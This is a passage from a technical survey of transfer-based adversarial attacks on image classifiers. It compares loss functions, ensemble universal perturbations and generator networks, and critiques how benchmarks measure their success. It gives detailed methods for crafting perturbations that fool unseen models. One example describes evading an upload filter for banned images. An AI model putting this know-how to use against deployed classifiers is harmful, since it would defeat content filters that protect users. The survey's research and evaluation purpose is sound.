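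Weak baselines can also make a new method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues ran old and new methods together in their benchmark. Variance tuning (VMI), which smooths the momentum attack with gradients from nearby points, averaged 52.7% across all models, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues also show that several papers compared image transformations with momentum attacks instead of with other transformations, which usually do better. The advantage of the negative Hessian trace method is similarly uncertain, because Long and colleagues compared it with RAP and PGN but not with MEF, which beat both in the benchmark.

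Which method transfers best can depend on the choice of victims. DeCoWA, which bends the image slightly before computing each gradient, fooled VGG-16 more often than L2T did (98.7% vs. 95.1%) but fooled the transformer PiT less often (63.9% vs. 80.6%). Victims that resemble the surrogate also make transfer look easier than it is. The examples that Long and colleagues generated on Inception-v3 fooled the related Inception-ResNet-v2 94.2% of the time but Swin-B only 42.6%.

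Attacks with equal perturbation budgets can differ in how visible their changes are. The budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but not how many values change or what pattern the changes form. For example, a budget of 16/255 allows an attack to change every value by 16, or a few by 16 and the rest by 2. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks on five measures of visual quality, and almost all transfer attacks did worse than the plain iterated attack within the same budget. Some of the improvement in transfer may therefore come from using more of the budget or using it more visibly. Wang and colleagues compare only success rates, so their benchmark can't be used to determine how much.

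#### Accidental corrections

A perturbation can also accidentally cause the victim to correctly classify an image it originally misclassified. The accidental correction rate is the share of originally misclassified images for which this happens.

Suppose a victim model gets 200 of 1,000 original images wrong. An attack makes it misclassify 300 of the other 800, but also corrects 50 of its 200 mistakes. The strict success rate, which counts only images that were originally correct, is 300/800, or 37.5%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack gives 450/1,000, or 45%. The victim's accuracy falls by 25 percentage points, from 80% to 55%, because the 50 corrections offset 50 of the 300 new errors. The accidental correction rate is 50/200, or 25%.

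Zhao and colleagues chose images that their undefended convolutional networks all classified correctly, but some defences misclassified some of them before any attack. One adversarially trained model was wrong on 22.2% of the unaltered images and on 22.1% after the plain iterated attack. The attack's reported 22.1% success rate therefore reflects no overall increase in errors.

The results are stranger with NRP, a network that tries to clean adversarial changes from an image. With NRP in place, the classifier got 9.8% of unaltered images wrong, but only 2.0% wrong after an attack by a trained generator called GAP. The attack and the cleaning together must have accidentally corrected at least about 80% of the original errors. The attack's 2.0% success rate therefore corresponds to an improvement in the classifier's accuracy on these images.

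Counting only the images that the victim originally classified correctly removes both distortions from the success rate. Reporting the accidental correction rate as well shows whether an attack specifically causes errors or just makes answers less stable. Jiang and Chen state for each result whether they counted all images, those the victim classified correctly, or those both models classified correctly. The choice changed their estimates by whole percentage points. For example, the harm from DI against the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B was 16.2 points on all images and 19.0 on those the victim classified correctly.

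#### What has changed since the earlier critique

Zhao and colleagues judged that only about half of earlier comparisons of transfer were fair. They tested 23 attacks, mainly for untargeted transfer, and their only undefended transformer was ViT. *BlackboxBench* (2023) was another early benchmark of black-box attacks. Wang and colleagues cover far more methods, compare targeted attacks across several families and use four transformers, so their results are much better evidence of whether an attack works across architectures. They also ask researchers to save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because rounding pixel values to whole numbers can remove part of the adversarial change.

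In other respects the newer benchmark, by Wang and colleagues, is less strict. They fixed the number of steps and counted every wrong answer as a success, while Zhao and colleagues gave similar attacks the same number of copies, ran them to convergence and measured how visible the perturbations were. Neither study gave all attack families the same number of gradients. Wu and colleagues gave the two attacks in their smoothing test equal numbers of gradients, so this is practical at least for two methods at a time.

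## Negative (wrong) classes in the attack's loss function

Most of the methods in those benchmarks keep the cross-entropy loss and change how the attacker computes or uses its gradient. An attacker can also change the loss itself, which determines how strongly the attack raises or lowers each class's logit. The loss can steer an image towards one wrong class, raise the logits of many wrong classes, or suppress some of them.

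Negative Class Guidance (NCG) is an untargeted attack from a team led by Zhu Hegui at Northeastern University (NEU) in Shenyang, China. According to NEU's *Professor Zhu Hegui's Research Team from the Department of Mathematics* (2026), the attack uses a surrogate model's outputs to find directions in which the model's decision is weak, then introduces "high-confidence negative samples" to improve the direction of each update. An attacker can combine NCG with most existing methods, and the university reports that it significantly improves transfer across architectures.

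The announcement gives no formula, and it is unclear whether the "negative samples" are pictures of wrong classes, which would make NCG similar to Admix, or the wrong classes that the surrogate scores highly, which would make NCG a change to the loss. The announcement also gives no success rates, so it is weak evidence that the guidance works. But other losses use high-scoring wrong classes, and researchers have measured how well attacks using several of these losses transfer.

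### How an untargeted attack picks a wrong class

Even a plain untargeted attack behaves much like a targeted one. Suppose a classifier has four classes and gives an image the logits 5, 4, 2 and 0, with the true class first. The probabilities are about 0.702, 0.258, 0.035 and 0.005, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$p - y = (-0.298,\; +0.258,\; +0.035,\; +0.005)$$

The attack pushes the true class down by 0.298 and the three negative classes up by the same total. The runner-up gets 0.258, which is 87% of that total. The third class gets 12% and the last class gets less than 2%.

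The imbalance grows as the attack proceeds. If the logits move to 3, 6, 2 and 0, the surrogate already predicts the runner-up, and that class now receives 98% of the upward push. The attack is now in effect targeted at the runner-up, although nobody chose that class as a target. Which class is the runner-up depends on the surrogate's scores, and it might be a different class for a victim model with slightly different scores.

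An attacker who wants to follow the runner-up more closely can use a margin loss:

$$L_{margin} = \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y$$

This loss has a gradient of −1 for the true class, +1 for the highest-scoring negative class and 0 for all others. Researchers often call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in their white-box attack.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, went the other way and designed a loss that treats all negative classes alike. Relative cross-entropy takes the ordinary loss for the true class and subtracts the average of the losses for all $K$ classes:

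$$L_{RCE} = J(x, y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(x, k)$$

The formula becomes simpler when written out in logits. Each $J(x,k)$ equals $-z_k$ plus a term that is the same for every class, and these shared terms cancel. What remains is

$$L_{RCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_y$$

The attack raises the average logit and lowers the true class's logit. In the four-class example, the gradient of its loss is −0.75 for the true class and +0.25 for each negative class, regardless of their logits.

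These losses lie on a single scale set by the temperature, a number by which Zhang and colleagues divide the logits before applying softmax. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between classes and makes cross-entropy behave like the margin loss, while a high temperature shrinks them and makes it behave like relative cross-entropy. The table shows how the upward push divides among the negative classes in the example.

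| Negative class | Margin loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, temperature 4 | Relative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up (logit 4) | 100% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 33.3% |
| Third (logit 2) | 0% | 11.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Last (logit 0) | 0% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 33.3% |

If high-scoring negative classes are good guides for an untargeted attack, transfer should improve towards the left of this table.

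### Following the runner-up against spreading the push

Zhang and colleagues tested the three losses on 1,000 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Each attack took 20 steps of 4/255. They ran each loss once with the plain iterated attack and once with a combination of momentum, diverse inputs and a smoothed gradient. They recorded the success rate and the true class's rank among the victim's 1,000 classes. The rank is 1 if the attack failed and 1,000 if the victim gives the true class the lowest probability.

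Averaged over the five victim models (DenseNet-121, VGG-16, ResNet-152, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), their figures are as follows.

| Loss | Plain attack: success | Plain attack: rank of true class | Combined attack: success | Combined attack: rank of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 69.2% | 17 | 93.2% | 72 |
| Cross-entropy | 69.8% | 37 | 95.5% | 194 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76 | 95.6% | 388 |

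The margin loss, which uses only the leading negative class, had the lowest average success rate in both settings. The differences were small, though, and with the plain attack the margin loss did slightly better than the other two losses against DenseNet-121. Results on small photographs were also mixed. On CIFAR-100, relative cross-entropy averaged 96.9% and the margin loss 93.8%, but on CIFAR-10 the margin loss did better, with 99.4% against 98.3%. This may be because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the surrogate and the victim more often have the same leading negative class.

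The rank of the true class changed far more than the success rate did. Relative cross-entropy pushed the true class about twice as far down the ranking as ordinary cross-entropy did. Whether this matters depends on how the victim model is used. A photo service that shows only the most likely label is equally wrong whether the true class ranks 2nd or 388th. But a filter that blocks uploads when a banned class is among the top five labels would catch a banned image if its true class ranked 2nd and miss it if that class ranked 388th.

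Zhang and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. They observed that a network's logits almost always sum to nearly zero, so with three classes the possible outputs lie on a plane, and each class points in its own direction from the centre. The margin loss moves an image straight across the nearest boundary, the quickest way to change the predicted class. Relative cross-entropy moves it directly away from the true class, and converges a little more slowly at first because it ignores which boundary is nearest.

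On the surrogate, relative cross-entropy drove the true class to last place in every case, while cross-entropy pushed it to an average rank of 753 and the margin loss to 390. The examples made with relative cross-entropy also withstood changes to the image better. After random noise was added, the true class's rank was 201 with relative cross-entropy, 71 with cross-entropy and 33 with the margin loss. These tests ran on the surrogate, so they measure how robust an example is, not whether it transfers.

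### Why targeted cross-entropy fades

A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy loss for the target class $t$. If the target is the third class in the example, the attack pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.965 and pushes the others down with strengths of 0.702, 0.258 and 0.005. Once the logits have moved to 2, 1, 8 and 0, the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99.6%, and the push on its logit has shrunk to 0.0037, about 260 times smaller than at the start.

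The loss treats the job as done, but the attacker may need more. A lead of six points on the surrogate can turn into a deficit on the victim, because only part of each change carries over. Separating the size of the push from its direction shows what happens:

$$-\frac{\partial J(x,t)}{\partial z} = (1-p_t)\Big(e_t - \sum_{j \ne t} q_j\, e_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

Here $e_c$ is a vector with a 1 for class $c$ and 0 for every other class. The factor $1-p_t$ sets the size of the gradient, which shrinks to zero as the target's probability approaches 1. The bracket gives the direction, which raises the target's score and lowers every other class's score in proportion to $q_j$, its share of the remaining probability. An untargeted attack avoids this shrinking gradient because its factor is $1-p_y$, which grows as the attack succeeds.

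The simplest remedy is the logit loss, $L = -z_t$. Minimizing it raises the target's logit $z_t$, and its gradient with respect to $z_t$ has magnitude 1 at every step, however confident the surrogate has become. The loss does not include the negative classes' logits.

Relative cross-entropy is almost equivalent to the logit loss in a targeted attack. With 1,000 classes, it pushes the target logit up with a weight of 0.999 and each of the others down with a weight of 0.001. The logits also add up to nearly zero, so the average that the loss subtracts hardly varies. It is therefore unsurprising that Zhang and colleagues found their loss about as good at targeted transfer as an earlier method built on the logit loss.

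Li and colleagues had tried a different remedy two years earlier. They were concerned with attacks that use momentum. When new gradients become tiny, they can no longer change the running total, and the attack keeps repeating its old direction, a problem they call noise curing. They replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance between the model's output and the target class. In this geometry, which fills the inside of a ball, a small movement near the edge counts as a long one:

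$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

The target class lies near the edge, so the gradient does not die away as the example approaches it.

### Pushing away from the true class and other rivals

To this distance Li and colleagues added their triplet loss, which measures by angle how far the example is from its target class and from its true class. For a logit vector $z$ and a class $c$ with a positive logit, the distance is $1 - z_c/\|z\|$. Putting this into the triplet formula gives

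$$L_{trip} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|z\|} + \gamma\right)$$

In the four-class example, $\|z\|$ is $\sqrt{45}$, so the loss for the third class is $3/\sqrt{45} + \gamma$, or about $0.45 + \gamma$. The loss reaches zero when the target's logit exceeds the true class's by $\gamma\|z\|$, and from then on it has no effect. It also doesn't prevent another class from overtaking both.

Zhang and colleagues compared the combined Poincaré and triplet loss with cross-entropy and with their own loss, using 200 steps. Every figure in the table is the average targeted success on the same four victims: VGG-16, ResNet-152, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The second surrogate in the last column is DenseNet-121.

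| Targeted loss | Plain attack, one surrogate | Combined attack, one surrogate | Combined attack, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.3% | 20.5% | 40.0% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 1.2% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 3.4% | 42.7% | 62.3% |

All three losses reached the target class on the surrogates at least 98% of the time in the two combined columns, so the large differences there are in how well the attacks transfer. The choice of loss matters much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. With one surrogate, relative cross-entropy succeeded more than twice as often as ordinary cross-entropy.

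The triplet loss helped with one surrogate but lost its advantage with two, and on CIFAR-10 it did clearly worse than cross-entropy, averaging 72.2% against 92.5%. Pushing away from the true class may still be useful, but combining the triplet term with the Poincaré distance did not reliably improve transfer. Because the comparison tested the two together, it can't show which one caused the weak results.

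A triplet loss holds back only one rival. In the earlier panda example, an attack aimed at "bucket" failed because "gibbon" rose above it on the victim. An attacker could respond by lowering the logits of every non-target class in which the surrogate has high confidence, while raising the target's:

$$L = -z_t + \lambda \sum_{j \in H} z_j$$

Here $H$ contains the true class and the other high-confidence classes, and λ sets the weight on suppressing them. In the panda case, $H$ would include "gibbon". Ordinary cross-entropy already suppresses these classes, but its effect weakens as their probabilities fall, while the effect of this term stays constant.

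Suppressing a negative class can slow the rise of the target's score, because the pixel change that raises the target "bucket" most efficiently may also raise "gibbon" a little. Excluding that change makes the attack more selective but less efficient at raising "bucket". Suppression should help most when the surrogate and the victim have the same leading rivals to the target. If the victim's strongest rival is a class that the surrogate scores low, the attack uses part of its perturbation budget to suppress the wrong class.

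*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies an untargeted gradient in every round to obstruct the targeted perturbation, so that only changes that withstand it remain effective. RAP similarly uses an opposing perturbation to weaken the image before each update. Another component of the 2025 method works on the network's internal representations, moving the example into the target class's region and away from those of other classes.

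The method raised targeted transfer by 16.1% on convolutional networks and by 21.4% on vision transformers, compared with the best earlier attacks built on competition. These gains from the whole method support combining attraction to a target with opposition and with distance from other classes, but they do not measure the effect of the negative classes alone.

### Making surrogates agree about the wrong classes

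An attacker with several surrogates can use negative classes for another purpose. Weng, Luo and colleagues studied universal perturbations in *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks*. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. They trained each pattern on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the logits of three surrogate models, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

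Attacking three surrogates together can produce an example fitted mainly to one of them. When Weng and colleagues fed the networks a finished targeted pattern on its own, the averaged logits had a correlation of 1.00 with VGG-16's logits, but only 0.72 with ResNet-50's and 0.73 with DenseNet-121's.

An obvious correction is to penalise disagreement between each surrogate and the average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Weng and colleagues split it into two parts:

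$$KL = KL_{target} + (1-p_t)\, KL_{non\text{-}target}$$

The first part compares how the models split probability between the target class and all other classes. The second compares how they divide the remaining probability among those other classes. The second part is weighted by $1-p_t$, the same factor that weakens targeted cross-entropy, so it shrinks toward zero as the attack succeeds.

Two models can both give the target 99% but divide the remaining 1% differently between two other classes, one in the ratio 90 to 10 and the other 50 to 50. These splits differ considerably, and the second part alone comes to 0.37, but after multiplication by the factor of 0.01 it adds only 0.0037 to the total.

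Weng and colleagues therefore drop the target class and penalise only the second part, at full strength. They also adjust the surrogates' weights during the attack so that the model hardest to fool counts more. The table compares average success rates on eight victims, all convolutional networks. For the targeted attack, the figures are averages over eight target classes.

| Method | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
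|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, averaged logits | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| Equal weights, averaged losses | 65.1% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted weights | 72.5% | 21.9% |
| Adjusted weights and agreement on the other classes | 77.0% | 26.8% |

The agreement term seems to add four or five percentage points beyond what adjusted weights achieve, though the last two rows may also differ in how they combine the surrogates' outputs. Compared with averaged logits, the targeted pattern succeeded more often on two surrogates but less often on the third. Its success rate rose from 32.9% to 63.2% on ResNet-50 and fell from 69.7% to 58.5% on VGG-16.

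In a targeted attack, this method's "non-target" classes include the true class, so they differ slightly from negative classes. The loss term uses the order of the wrong classes as extra information about how each network classifies the image, which keeps the attack from fitting only one network. It does not push the image towards any non-target class. This method may be the best-supported use of wrong classes in the loss, because the comparison with adjusted weights removes one of the main alternative explanations. However, the evidence concerns patterns that must work on thousands of images, and an example made for a single photograph might benefit less.

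### Which negative class to aim at

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so an attacker can pick an easy one and run a targeted attack towards it. The natural choice is the wrong class with the highest logit, because its logit is already close to the true class's and because models that misclassify an image often choose the same wrong class, one similar to the true class.

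The class with the highest score is not always the easiest to reach, though. What counts is how large a change the image needs. Near the original image, the distance to the boundary between the true class and class $j$ is roughly the gap between their logits divided by how fast the gap can close:

$$d_j \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)\|}$$

In the four-class example, the runner-up trails by 1 point and the third class by 3. If the gradient in the denominator has length 0.5 for the runner-up and 2 for the third class, the distances are 2 and 1.5, so the third class is closer even though its score is lower. When the budget limits each pixel value separately, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its length.

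MALT, a white-box attack for testing models, ranks candidate classes by a rule of this kind instead of by their scores alone, to find weaknesses that an attack on the top-scoring classes would miss. The rule may not help with transfer, because it depends on the gradient at one point of one network, and Wu and colleagues showed that much of that gradient can be noise specific to that network. A class that looks close because of an irregularity in the surrogate may be far away on the victim. Testing this would require computing the rankings on many pairs of models and checking how often they agree.

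Kurakin and colleagues made the opposite choice and targeted the least likely class, which works poorly for moving an image far from its true class. On ResNet-50 itself, Zhang and colleagues found that cross-entropy aimed at the least likely class left the true class at an average rank of 491, compared with 753 for ordinary untargeted cross-entropy. Relative cross-entropy showed the same pattern, with an average rank of 687 when aimed at the least likely class and 1,000 when untargeted. The attack uses its perturbation budget to raise the score of one distant class, and the true class falls only as a side effect. These results are again on the surrogate, and Zhang and colleagues did not include this option in their transfer tests of untargeted attacks.

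In Weng and colleagues' results, the best untargeted pattern fooled the eight victim models 77.0% of the time, while the best targeted patterns caused any wrong answer, target class or not, only 62.6% of the time. Aiming at a fixed class therefore seems to reduce the chance of an error, although the two attacks also used different basic losses. A universal pattern must use the same target for every image, but an attacker working on a single image can pick a class that suits it, which should narrow the gap.

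A target can also change as the attack proceeds. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Category Similarity-Driven Dynamic Fake Target Adversarial Attack Methods*, choose temporary targets by class similarity and update the image with two gradients that work together. They argue that earlier attacks ignore the relations between classes and so overfit to the features of one model. They report better results than existing methods with one or several surrogates, and in combination with other attacks. Their reasoning fits Waseda and colleagues' finding that models that disagree often still predict related classes. Class similarity comes partly from the photographs, which are common to all the models, whereas the exact scores are specific to one network.

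In the simplest version of the idea, the attacker runs a few untargeted steps, notes which negative class scores highest, and targets that class from then on. This could save queries in a query-based random-search attack, which may otherwise drift between several wrong classes without reaching any, but saving queries does not necessarily improve transfer. Locking onto one class should add little to a margin loss, which already raises only the highest-scoring negative class. The two would differ only when another negative class overtakes the locked one, and the locked attack would then be targeting a class that is no longer the closest.

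### Separating class guidance from a better gradient

Using negative classes in the loss usually changes both which classes the attack pushes and how the gradient behaves from step to step, so a gain in transfer could come from either change.

The size of the gradient is the easier part to rule out. Multiplying the loss gradient with respect to every logit by the same positive number multiplies every pixel's gradient by that number, but the sign method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Pixel gradients of 3 and −1 therefore produce the same step as 0.003 and −0.001. The scaling in a momentum attack also removes the size.

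In the untargeted tests, the three losses differed only in how they divided the upward push among the negative classes, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of guidance by score. Spreading the push equally over all negative classes, instead of applying it only to the runner-up, changed average success by about two points.

The same argument casts doubt on the usual explanation for targeted attacks. If the attack discards the gradient's size, a shrinking gradient cannot by itself explain why relative cross-entropy did twice as well as cross-entropy. Rounding may account for some of the gap. At the usual 32-bit precision, if the target's logit exceeds every other logit by more than about 17, the computer rounds the target's probability to exactly 1. The computed gradient for the target's logit is then zero, and rescaling cannot restore it.

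Fading also matters when an attacker adds gradients of different sizes before taking the sign. Averaging the losses of several surrogates does this, giving more weight to the surrogates on which the target is still weak. A constant push gives all surrogates equal weight. Li and colleagues' noise curing is another example, because it arises when momentum adds small new gradients to large old ones.

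Cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy also differ in the direction of their gradients. As the surrogate becomes more confident in the target class, cross-entropy still lowers the logits of the classes the surrogate ranks next, and these can change between steps. Relative cross-entropy ignores this ranking and applies the same push to the logits at every step. Its advantage could mean that the classes the surrogate ranks next are misleading, or simply that a constant push works better than a changing one.

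An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by fixing the wrong classes' shares of the push at their first-step values. The push would then be steady but still depend on the surrogate's scores. If transfer rose to the level of relative cross-entropy, steadiness would be the cause. If transfer stayed low, the scores would be a poor basis for setting the shares.

Zhang and colleagues also found that perturbations with a greater ℓ2 length transferred better, even when the limit per pixel value stayed the same. With a fixed step size, more steps improved transfer, and a long enough iterated attack beat the one-step attack. They suggest that iterated examples often transfer poorly because a short run leaves much of the allowed change unused, which may partly explain why ten steps did worse than one in the 2026 benchmark. A new loss could likewise improve transfer by using more of the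 allowed change, so a fair test would report perturbation length alongside success rates.

The most informative control for a method such as NCG would change only how the negative classes are chosen. The attacker would run the method once with the classes it selects and once with random ones, using the same number of gradients each time. Any advantage that remained with random classes would come from the extra computation or the smoother gradient, so only the difference between the two runs would measure the effect of the guidance.

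## Generator networks guided by negative classes

Most attacks described so far work on one image at a time and recompute the surrogate's gradient at every step. An attacker can instead train a second network, called a generator, that turns any image into an adversarial example. The generator can take a picture or a description of a negative class as an extra input. This input carries far more information about the class than the class's single logit in a loss function.

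### Training once for every image

Training keeps the surrogate $f$ fixed and adjusts only the generator's weights $\theta$. For a target class $t$, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(f(x + G_\theta(x)),\, t\big)\right], \qquad \|G_\theta(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The generator $G_\theta$ receives an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation. Several generators stay within the budget by passing their raw output through tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying the result by ε. The surrogate classifies the altered image, and backpropagation carries the loss through the surrogate into the generator. After training, the generator needs only one pass to perturb a new image. In timings from *AIM*, a plain generator took 3.0 milliseconds per image and projected gradient descent took 543.5.

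An attack on a single image can exploit any irregularity in the surrogate's loss near that image. A generator has to use the same weights for every training image, so exploiting an irregularity near only one of them barely lowers the average loss. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, and their results seem to support it. They used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 as the victim and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Two iterated attacks designed for targeted transfer made the victim predict the target class 12.7% and 16.1% of the time, while C-GSP, an earlier generator, did so 64.2% of the time.

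The protection is only partial, because every training image passes through the same surrogate, so the generator can still learn that network's quirks. Newer iterated attacks have also caught up with generators. On the same pair of models, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, measured 74.2% for Everywhere Attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the best targeted generator, M3D, averaged 46.8% over all 13 models, while the iterated attack L2T averaged 56.6%. Generators also learn from tens of thousands of photographs that most iterated attacks never use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training once.

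### How AIM uses a guiding image

*AIM*, by Teng Li, Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang of Fudan University, gives the generator a second picture as a guide. In a targeted attack, the guide is a random picture of the target class. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as success, the guide still comes from a negative class, which is a wrong class chosen at random.

A semantic injection module feeds the guide into the generator. It resizes the guiding image to match the generator's current feature map $f$, and small convolutions compute a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$ from it:

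$$f' = (1+\alpha)\,f + \beta$$

Suppose a feature has the value 2 at some position, and the guide gives an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of −0.4 there. The module changes the value to 2.6. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both zero, the feature would pass through unchanged. Each position has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the module can preserve details of the guide's layout that a class label doesn't include, such as where an owl's eyes are.

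The targeted version trains the generator with two losses. The first compares the surrogate's logits $z$ for the adversarial example $x'$, the original image $x$ and the guide $g$:

$$L_{logit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|z(x') - z(g)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big(0,\; m - \|z(x') - z(x)\|\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the example's logits towards the guide's. The second pushes them away from the original's, but only up to a distance $m$ of 0.2. That is a small distance between two lists of 1,000 logits, so the push probably stops early and the pull does most of the work. The other loss compares features $h$ from a middle layer of the surrogate:

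$$L_{feat} = \cos\big(h(x'), h(x)\big) - \cos\big(h(x'), h(g)\big)$$

Lowering it moves the example's features away from the original image and towards the guide, much like a triplet loss without a margin.

The untargeted version keeps the first half of $L_{feat}$ and adds a term with 16 guides from a single wrong class. It is unclear what this term does. The printed formula averages the similarity between the guides and the original image. It doesn't include the adversarial example, so it would give the generator no gradient. The term did affect the results, so the code presumably computes something else. Li, Ma and Jiang write in the text that the term forces the example closer to the wrong class, which would be guidance towards a negative class, but in a figure caption that the loss pushes the example away from both the original and the guide.

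### What AIM achieved

For the untargeted test, Li, Ma and Jiang used VGG-16 as the surrogate and limited perturbations to 10/255. The table shows the average accuracy of ten ImageNet models, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The convolutional average includes VGG-16 itself. BIA is an earlier generator that disrupts middle-layer features.

| Attack | Seven convolutional networks | Three transformers |
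|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| BIA | 35.5% | 71.4% |
| AIM | 25.3% | 70.2% |

AIM clearly did best on the convolutional networks. On the transformers it did slightly worse than plain projected gradient descent, although the paper reports an advantage on both kinds of model.

The targeted gains were much larger. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, AIM averaged 61.5% over the same ten models, compared with 42.6% for TTP, a generator from 2021. On the three transformers, AIM reached 21.0%, compared with 5.8% for TTP. But Wang and colleagues found that TTP did better, averaging 29.9% compared with 23.2% for AIM, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The original tests covered only three target classes (great grey owl, goose and French bulldog), so the choice of targets may account for some of the discrepancy.

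No experiment in the paper removes the guiding image completely. The closest untargeted test drops the guide term from the loss but still feeds the guide in through the module. On classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, adding the term lowered average accuracy from 50.5% to 40.3%. In the targeted attack, the logit loss alone gave 16.5%, the feature loss alone 42.1% and the two together 61.5%.

The choice of guide also affected the attack. With the owl as the target class, random guides gave 57.2%, and two sets of hand-picked, representative guides gave 62.6% and 65.1%. Guides chosen by CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave only about 51%. Part of AIM's advantage over other generators could still come from its extra layers and new losses. Testing a generator of the same design with a blank guide would show how much. For the untargeted attack, guides from the true class would be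 another useful control.

### From class labels to class pictures

C-GSP describes the target class with a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the class's position. The vector has no information about what the class looks like, so the generator must learn this entirely from the surrogate's outputs.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, the paper that introduced TTP, used photographs of the target class instead. Their generator makes the surrogate's outputs for altered images, $P'$, resemble its outputs for about 1,300 real pictures of the class, $Q$:

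$$L = KL(P' \,\|\, Q) + KL(Q \,\|\, P')$$

Suppose the surrogate typically gives real fire trucks 90% for "fire truck" and 6% for "tow truck". Cross-entropy would keep pushing "fire truck" towards 100%, whereas this loss also rewards matching the 6% for "tow truck", so the scores of other classes help describe the target. One further loss applies the same matching to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies, and another compares how similar the images within each group are. On a hard victim trained on stylised pictures, distribution matching alone succeeded more than twice as often as earlier generators that used cross-entropy.

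*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents TTAA, which adds a discriminator, a small network that learns to distinguish the middle-layer features of adversarial examples from those of real target pictures. The generator learns to fool the discriminator. With a budget of 16/255, examples made using VGG-19 and tested on DenseNet-121 reached 95.1% over three target classes, compared with 41.2% for TTP.

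Fang and colleagues' CGNC replaced the one-hot vector with text. CLIP turns a phrase such as "a photo of a sea lion" into 512 numbers, and the generator combines these with the image through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on the text separately. TGAF, from Liu, Peng and colleagues, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn the class name into four 64 by 64 grids of numbers, which have a spatial layout like a picture's. During training, TGAF also hides random blocks of the perturbation, so that the remaining parts must produce the target class on their own.

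The next table gives targeted success on DenseNet-121 with a budget of 16/255, averaged over eight target classes. The figures for the first three methods come from Fang and colleagues, and those for the last come from Liu, Peng and colleagues.

| Method | What describes the target class | From ResNet-152 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | One-hot vector | 64.2% | 46.4% |
| TTP | Outputs for real pictures | 83.0% | 33.5% |
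| CGNC | Text embedding | 85.7% | 63.0% |
| TGAF | Two-dimensional tensor | 87.9% | 78.3% |

TTP trains a separate generator for each target class, while the other three methods use a single generator for all eight classes. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned CGNC for each class separately, it reached 91.1% from ResNet-152.

The ablations are only weak evidence that richer class information caused the rise. When Fang and colleagues removed the cross-attention, text embeddings beat one-hot vectors by at most 3.2 points across four victim models. Cross-attention added another 3.7 to 7.9 points, but they did not test cross-attention with one-hot vectors.

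The case for two-dimensional tensors is even weaker. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, TGAF averaged 59.1% over nine victims and CGNC averaged 53.9%. Without its random masking, TGAF averaged 53.2%. The masking therefore accounts for all of TGAF's lead in this comparison, and CGNC might gain as much from it.

### Planted features or shared blind spots

Liu, Peng and colleagues describe a targeted perturbation as "implanting" features of the target class. On this reading, a perturbation aimed at "sea lion" transfers because it contains faint sea lion features, which other networks recognise as they would in a photograph. The competing explanation is that networks trained in similar ways have the same weaknesses, so a pattern unrelated to real sea lions can produce the same wrong answer in all of them. Non-robust features make it harder to choose between these explanations, because they are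 real patterns in photographs of the class that people do not notice.

CGNC's perturbations are the most direct evidence for planting. Some visibly contain shapes that resemble the target class. Fang and colleagues also amplified the perturbations and fed them, without the underlying photographs, to three unseen classifiers. The classifiers predicted the target class with much higher confidence from CGNC's perturbations than from C-GSP's.

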